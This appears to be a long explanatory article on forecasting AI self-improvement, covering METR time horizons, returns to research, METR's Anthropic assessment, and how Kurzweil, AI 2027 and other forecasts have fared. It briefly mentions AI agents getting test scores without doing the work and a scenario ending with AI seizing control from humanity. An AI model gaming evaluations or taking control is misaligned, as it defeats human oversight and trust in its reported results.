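Nordhaus defined the singularity as economic growth above 20 percent a year. In his simulation, growth reaches that rate when capital receives about 80 percent of income. Extending the recent trend in capital's share, he estimated that this would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Using the trend in information capital, he estimated that it would take more than a century. He concluded that the singularity "is not near".

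The tests are good evidence that no economy-wide acceleration was under way by 2015. The dates are much less reliable, because Nordhaus drew straight lines through quantities that should change faster as a singularity approaches. An explosion that began inside a few AI companies would also barely affect national capital shares until other firms bought the results. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows the six indicators from the 2021 version of Nordhaus's paper. The lab cautions that positive readings would be consistent with a takeoff but would not prove that one was coming.

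### Estimates for AI software

For AI research, the important number is λ/β for software, which researchers call r, or the returns to research effort. They estimate it by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Tadepalli collects estimates by Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Researchers | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
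|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, and so is the default of 1.25 in *GATE*. But only the range for language models lies entirely above 1.

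The estimates could also be wrong in either direction. Computing power grew quickly over the same years, and some software improvements work well only at large scale. According to Chan and colleagues, this would make r look higher than it would be with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers. This misses contributors in neighbouring fields, which could push the estimate up or down.

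Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to calculate how fast software efficiency would grow if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed it down. They average the estimates for three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take about 76 percent as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times faster than at the start.

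That timing is more sensitive to the parameter values than the prediction of acceleration is. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by a factor of about 2.6, whereas Tadepalli assumes that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. Halving both λ and β leaves r unchanged, so progress still accelerates, but it then takes about 32 months to reach the tenfold rate.

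Tadepalli also objects to measuring research effort as a single quantity. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer-science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. The tasks that still require humans limit the pace of research unless capability improves, and a company that gains capability without efficiency has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

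On recent trends, the return for capability is 3.45, well above the required 1. The return for efficiency is borderline at 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52, because efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. In simulations that drew each input at random from its plausible range, 49 percent of the draws produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the result depends on the ranges chosen. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which could make an explosion harder, and AI with better research judgement than any human, which could make one easier.

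Whitfill and Tom Cunningham are just as cautious about the numbers. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, they call the calibration in a related paper "very loose" but say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that AI is already speeding up its AI development, though Chan and colleagues judge that the gains are still too small for an explosion.

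Tadepalli finds that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all other inputs combined. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

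## Measurements of AI progress

How much AI could speed up its own development depends partly on how fast it is improving now, and ordinary test scores are a poor measure of that. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, and it is not obvious what a rise in score from 60 to 80 percent means beyond those problems. Once the best models solve nearly all of them, the score stops rising even if the models keep getting better. METR tries to address these limitations by converting test results into hours of human work, while the research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. During 2026, AI companies also began to publish figures from their own researchers' daily work, where AI does much worse than the tests suggest.

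### From tasks to time horizons

An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. METR explained in its announcement that it chose length because AI agents, which are models with tools for acting on a computer, seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

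METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task at least six times, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent got the score without doing the work.

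The agent now has a success rate on every task, from those that take a person a second to those that take more than 20 hours. METR fits a logistic curve to these rates:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50 percent horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The slope β measures how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours, the 80 percent horizon is 3 hours when β is 1, but only about 1.2 hours when β is 0.6. METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI developer Anthropic released in early 2026, are close to the second case.

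A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. An agent with that horizon succeeds on average about half the time, but its chance of success varies from task to task. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one.

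### Doubling times

In METR's first measurements, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision, found faster growth in recent years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements again in November.

| Version | Doubling time | Growth per year |
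|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models from 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Over two years, a doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by about 11, and one of 3.6 months multiplies it by about 100.

Some of the change between versions comes from the tasks, not the models. In January METR added 73 tasks and removed 15. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old task set and 131 days on the new one. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, so the line between them became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, so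 the increase in doubling time from 89 days to 3.6 months (about 110 days) does not show that progress has slowed.

METR describes the trend as exponential, and in the 2025 paper an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects a logistic trend because growth has shown no sign of slowing, so any fitted ceiling would be as unstable as Modis's ceilings were. Doubling times are shorter for recent models, which suggests that a single exponential may not fit the whole period. However, Lee (2026) warned in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the recent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

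### Errors in the hours

By early 2026, the best models could do most of METR's tasks, leaving few hard enough to measure their abilities. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50 percent time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

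The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. The January version had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the other 26. In a technical analysis of its method, METR calculated that 80 percent of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Because the estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, though METR could not rule out a correction of zero or of 60 percent.

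The choice of curve also affects the estimates. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit such failures only by becoming flatter. When METR changed all of the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the estimated 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved. The 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, as one would expect. Other reasonable curves lower recent 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the 50 percent horizon for Opus 4.6 by 40 percent, though Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

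These errors affect the doubling time much less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent. This is because making every horizon twice as long leaves the doubling time unchanged. Only an error that grows with task length changes the trend. For example, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, though ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this. Their fast times would make those tasks look shorter than they are and make growth look slower.

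Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that they are. It finds that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed most of that easier range between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and early 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a horizon of an hour, so some of the growth in those years may reflect the scale. The growth from one hour to twelve is harder to explain this way, because Fithian found that above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with each multiple of human time.

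*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* extends this doubt to every measure of AI. A degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the thermometer, but no scale of AI capability has equal steps, so progress may look exponential because of the scale rather than the ability being measured. The objection is correct, but it applies equally to claims that progress is slowing. Hours of human work are more informative than points on a test because they at least have a price.

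### Tasks that need judgement

METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people, partly stated goals and results that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues had already found that agents did worse on messier tasks. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, no model in the original paper exceeded a success rate of 30 percent on the messier half of the tasks. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

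Horizons also vary greatly by type of work. METR (2026) reports similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer visually, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. Longer tasks are also not always harder for models. On a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, and a model's chance of success.

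Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks in the November update that need judgement and bear on AI research. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results, works best where a computer can check the result at once, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to a choice of research direction that may take a year to prove right or wrong.

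This matters for recursive self-improvement because AI research contains both kinds of work, and the slower kind limits the pace of the research. METR's results are evidence that judgement was a bottleneck in November 2026. They provide little information about how long it will remain one, because judgement tasks have not been measured for long enough to show a trend.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

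The Epoch Capabilities Index uses scores from many benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. A model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high score, and researchers can compare old and new models even if they never took the same test. Index points can't be converted into hours or money.

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its brief of 11 November, it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, up from the previous high of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The five-point gain equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate. Less than a week later, Epoch AI found that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

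Epoch AI found that AI capabilities had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that gives models no outside tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for that benchmark. Epoch AI notes that the three measures cover work that computers can check automatically and that other work may not have sped up in the same way, which agrees with METR's finding on judgement.

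Results in mathematics provide evidence of AI progress from outside the benchmarks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. This conjecture about prime numbers had been open since 1859, so the model could not have copied the proof from its training data.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Benchmarks measure what AI can do, but the feedback models require an estimate of how much AI speeds up the development of better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct outside attempt to measure this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, working hours equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees. The team interviewed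 about fifteen Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

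When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. The first explanation would make the 1.9 less credible and the second would make it more so, but the published data do not show which is right.

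The estimate also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding unreleased models makes that explanation harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the Mythos jump might be partly temporary if Anthropic used an unusual amount of computing power, and that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the overall acceleration, but it agrees that Anthropic's benchmarks are running out of problems the models can't solve.

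The share of the speed-up that comes from AI is more uncertain. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described early signs of such contributions. Lorica (2026) stresses in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

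Readers can't check most of this, so they mainly have to trust METR on the 80 percent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, but Anthropic had also recently sold shares to the public and stood to benefit from a reputation for rapid progress. METR was willing to publish this complaint and to disclose that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, which is some reassurance about its independence.

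If the central estimate is right, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better models come from more computing power and better software. If each supplies half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. Software progress depends on both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't increase, researchers must become nine times as productive, since the square root of nine is three. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, uses a range of assumptions, allows for ideas getting harder to find, and estimates a roughly tenfold increase. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

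The calculation magnifies any error in its starting figure. With the all-developer figure of 1.4, the same steps require software to improve 1.8 times as fast and researchers to become only about three times as productive. An earlier METR trial with software developers showed that people find it hard to judge how much a tool speeds them up, so the staff's estimate is weak support for the higher number.

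### OpenAI's figures from real research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's own researchers use AI. It announced that OpenAI had built an "automated research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wrote that its researchers were producing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress would probably not increase as much.

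In November OpenAI followed this with a second report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. Agents succeeded without help on 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) took this as a sign that AI development could speed up. The result also qualifies the September announcement, since agents that complete some jobs lasting days may still fail, without help, at more than half of those lasting two to four hours.

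Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded on 79 percent of training-run checks but failed on 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. Some OpenAI researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agent computing in a day, so the company evidently considers the help valuable even at these success rates.

More activity does not necessarily mean more progress. Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects to treating such figures as evidence of an intelligence explosion. He argues that delegating a task is several steps away from automating it, that automating tasks is not the same as automating the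 research process, and that even automating the research process may not speed up progress. METR's estimate for Anthropic avoids part of this objection because it measures improvement in models rather than the amount of code produced, but it covers only tasks with checkable answers.

### Naam's comparison

The futurist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam has used the company figures to criticize forecasts that extend METR's trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) takes the METR horizon implied by a model's score on the Epoch index and compares it with the length of task that AI completes in real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the implied horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times Google's. The dates and horizons in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, are off by factors of more than 100.

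Naam also gives much larger ratios of 133 and 177. These divide the implied horizon of the best model available on 1 September, 26.7 hours, by the horizons implied by the companies' internal results, about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare each company's model with itself. Naam adds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted, so the gap was widening.

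One of the three objections Naam responds to in an addendum is that the Epoch index may be the wrong starting point. The 26.7-hour figure is not a METR measurement, and METR called anything above 16 hours unreliable with its earlier tasks. Converting points on one scale into hours on another adds further error. But METR's analysis suggests that its 80 percent horizons are, if anything, too short, and correcting that would widen Naam's gap. A poor choice of index could explain a factor of two or three much more easily than a factor of 33.

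Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so data from OpenAI and Google do not reflect the frontier. Tom's Hardware reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded on 76 percent of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. That is well above OpenAI's 46 percent in November, but the tasks differ and the report does not give their length. The near-tie between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the Epoch index also makes a very large lead unlikely, at least among released models. Even if Anthropic does lead, that would not explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse in use at OpenAI than their test scores imply. Naam wants Anthropic to publish comparable data, which would address the objection directly.

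The objection about impossible tasks is the strongest. METR checks its tasks before using them, but a researcher may give an agent a task that nobody could finish, because a file is missing or the idea behind it is wrong. If a fifth of the delegated tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent cannot complete more than 80 percent of them, and its 80 percent horizon falls to zero.

Smaller shares also have a large effect. OpenAI's results, about 12 minutes at 80 percent and a little over two hours at 50 percent, fit a slope β of about 0.6, much like that of Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks. With that slope, the effect on the measured horizon is as follows:

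| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80 percent horizon looks too short by a factor of | 50 percent horizon looks too short by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 15% | 10 | 1.8 |
| 17.5% | 32 | 2.1 |

If about one task in six were impossible, that alone could account for most of Naam's factor of 33. Nobody outside the companies knows the true share of impossible tasks, so the 80 percent level is a poor place to make the comparison.

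The comparison is safer at the 50 percent level, but a gap remains. OpenAI's agents had a real-work horizon of a little over two hours in the November report, while the older Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours on METR's tasks in early 2026. That gap is more than fivefold before allowing for any progress since, and impossible tasks are unlikely to explain more than about a factor of two. Some of the rest comes from how task length is measured. METR times outsiders who have never seen the project, whereas OpenAI's figures are for researchers who know their own code and would finish the same job sooner. A two-hour task at OpenAI might therefore count as considerably longer on METR's scale.

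Naam's claim about slow growth is less well supported at this level. With a slope of 0.6, a rise from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of the same length means the horizon grew almost sixfold in at most eight months, doubling about every three months. With a slope of 1, it would have doubled about every five months. Both figures are close to METR's 3.6 months. Researchers may also give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress, but they may equally have learned which jobs to avoid, which would exaggerate it.

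As Naam argues and METR itself warns, a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks does not mean that a company can hand over 12-hour jobs to a model. Forecasts that treat the two as equal will date automated research too early. However, a model whose horizon on real work is 33 times shorter than its test score implies is only about five doublings behind, or 18 months at the growth rate METR currently measures. The delay could be much longer if the share of failures unrelated to task length does not fall, because people would still have to check every result.

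## How past forecasts have fared

Many of the dates in published AI forecasts have now passed. Since 2021, most forecasts of what AI would be able to do have been too cautious. Forecasts of what society would do with it have a more mixed record, whoever made them.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast needs a date and a checkable claim, and someone other than the forecaster should check it. Modis, however, judged his own milestone forecast and also decided which events counted as milestones.

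The Brier score is the usual measure for forecasts given as probabilities. It is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. One who always says 50 percent always scores 0.25. A good score may only mean that the questions were easy, so scorers compare forecasters who answered the same questions, or compare them with a simple rule such as "the trend will continue".

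### Kurzweil's marks

In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would "disappear" by 2010, when they would sit inside clothing and write images directly onto the retina. Taken literally, this was false. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* considers a looser reading, in which phones and other small devices take over much of what computers did. That did happen, but BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had already been on sale for about three years when he spoke, so on this reading it was hardly a prediction.

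Kurzweil defended other predictions in a similar way. He had written that three-dimensional chips would be common in 2009. When a blogger questioned this, he replied that "many if not most" new chips were already three-dimensional. A 2008 market survey had projected that even by 2015 they would make up only about a quarter of the memory market and 6 percent of the rest. He also counted his prediction of displays built into eyeglasses as correct because some existed, noting that he had never said they would be common.

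Ray Kurzweil judged 89 of the 108 predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) to be entirely correct. He called another 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the predictions into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, from the website Youtopia, was harsher. Armstrong later repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019 from the same book.

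| Judge | Year predicted | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | about 24% | about 65% |

These percentages depend on how the scorer divides up the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true. Counting them separately gives Kurzweil one success out of two, although the second took no foresight. Related predictions, such as several claims about faster chips, can also all be right or all be wrong for the same reason.

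Armstrong thinks getting even 30 percent right is far better than chance, because many of the claims were specific and surprising. He calls Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. That seems fair, but nobody else answered the same questions in 1999, so it is hard to say how much better Kurzweil was than his contemporaries.

The five Kurzweil predictions for 2019 that every volunteer judge marked false all concerned virtual reality. One claimed that people would often prefer virtual contact to a partner who was nearby. The volunteers rated a prediction about encryption and the loss of privacy among the best. A commenter on the 2009 results thought that Kurzweil did better on software, such as speech recognition and translation, than on hardware or biology. His bet with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor that an AI will pass as human by 2029 should be easier to score,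 because it has a date, a $20,000 stake and an opponent who will not accept a generous reading.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a much more careful test. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Some were experts in fields such as AI or climate change, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on earlier questions, mostly about world events. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

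The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group of forecasters assigned to AI developments that later happened. The first three rows are for scores on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
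| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, for a Brier score of 0.95, and the experts had given it 8.6 percent, for a score of 0.84. The worst possible score is 1, so both groups were badly wrong, although the experts had thought the result almost four times as likely. One miss of this size could be bad luck, but four in a row are harder to explain that way. The four misses are not independent, however, because they all depended on how fast language models would improve.

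The forecasters were too optimistic about some climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 32 times the true amount, and the experts' was 60 times. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving trends.

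The institute also hoped to learn whose views about the distant future deserve more trust, but it found no significant correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk by 2100. The next set of questions resolves in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

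The institute has since turned to AI systems as forecasters. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that in July the institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its ForecastBench test. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, a forecast that also soon needed revision.

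### Kokotajlo's scenario for 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo, who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, started with the technology of the day and worked forward one obvious step at a time. He did not expect every detail to come true.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) extracted 35 predictions from the forecast's chapters on 2022 to 2024. It graded 19 as fully right, nine as ambiguous or partly right, and seven as wrong. The share that was fully right fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before. The evaluator was most impressed by a prediction that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 calculations. xAI's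 Grok-2, trained that year, used about 3 × 10^25.

The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on one person's intuition, so the exact counts deserve little weight. But other reviewers reached similar conclusions. Kokotajlo went through the story himself in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had foreseen models that take notes for themselves and run for longer before answering, and had named 2026 as the year of the AI assistant. He had wrongly expected developers to create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used problems in coding, mathematics and web research instead.

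Kokotajlo's largest political error was predicting that AI propaganda and censorship would become so effective that Americans would split into groups with separate internet services by 2026. This was also his largest error overall. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by his co-author Scott Alexander, also lists the missing wave of propaganda among the story's few errors. Kokotajlo now suspects that he extrapolated a political trend among technology companies. In 2021 many moderated content in ways that angered conservatives, but several later stopped or changed sides. He adds that AI's effect on opinion is hard to see from outside, so he may have been less wrong than he seems.

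A forecaster's good record is weaker evidence of skill than it seems if people noticed it only after the predictions came true. Many people have written about the future of AI, and the ones who turn out to be right become famous. Their next forecast is a fairer test, because readers know in advance to check it.

### AI 2027 and its moving dates

Kokotajlo published his next forecast, *AI 2027*, with colleagues in April 2025. In this scenario, clumsy AI agents appear in 2025, AI automates coding by early 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. The scenario ends with AI systems able to take control from humanity.

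Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a forecast of $18 billion. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5 percent.

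Some of these grades depend on decisions that a forecaster should not make alone. For example, the published chart of time horizons contained an error. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the intended curve predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the published curve predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo disclose both figures, but an outside judge would probably use the second, because readers saw the published curve.

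In April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent review, listed 27 of 53 predictions (51 percent) as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, but only 14 of those were confirmed. The share rises from 51 to 87 percent if the 22 predictions it listed as emerging or not yet testable are excluded.

By August the authors put progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. Naam found the scenario's task lengths more than 100 times too long for real work at OpenAI and Google, but also calls some of the group's predictions stunningly accurate. Both assessments can be right, because revenue and benchmark scores may follow the scenario closely while the work AI can do unaided inside a company lags far behind it.

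The authors first moved their own dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier. During 2025, AI progress fell short of the much faster pace that some people had thought plausible. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments for a time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was little more than two. The table shows the dates by which two of the authors thought there was an even chance that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The figures come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

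| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The scenario's date differs from the January dates only partly because its authors changed their minds. *AI 2027* described the course of events they considered most likely, and a median forecast falls later than that when there are many possible delays. Their forecasts also cover wide ranges. In August, Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that the milestone would arrive by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would not arrive before October 2070.

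Lifland, Halstead and colleagues made the latest and sharpest revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), writing on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define its arrival as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The November update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

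METR's assessment of Anthropic was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI already makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 percent. They then kept only the model runs that matched the new figure, which gave a median of February 2027. This is questionable because the model had just failed a test, a problem they partly acknowledge by looking for the error. The February date also depends directly on METR's estimate, and Anthropic kept much of the evidence for that estimate from publication. Simpler extrapolations, some of which use other data, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The mid-2028 date extends staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and one of the late-2027 dates extends a graph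 Anthropic shared of how far AI has automated its research tasks.

Revising forecasts often is a good habit, and moving them in both directions is better than always postponing them. But frequent revision makes forecasts harder to score, because critics and supporters can each pick the version that suits them. The November forecast is also hard to score because it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it would not apply if there were a long pause, and because outsiders may be unable to tell what a company "would rather" do.

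### Two corrections from 2026

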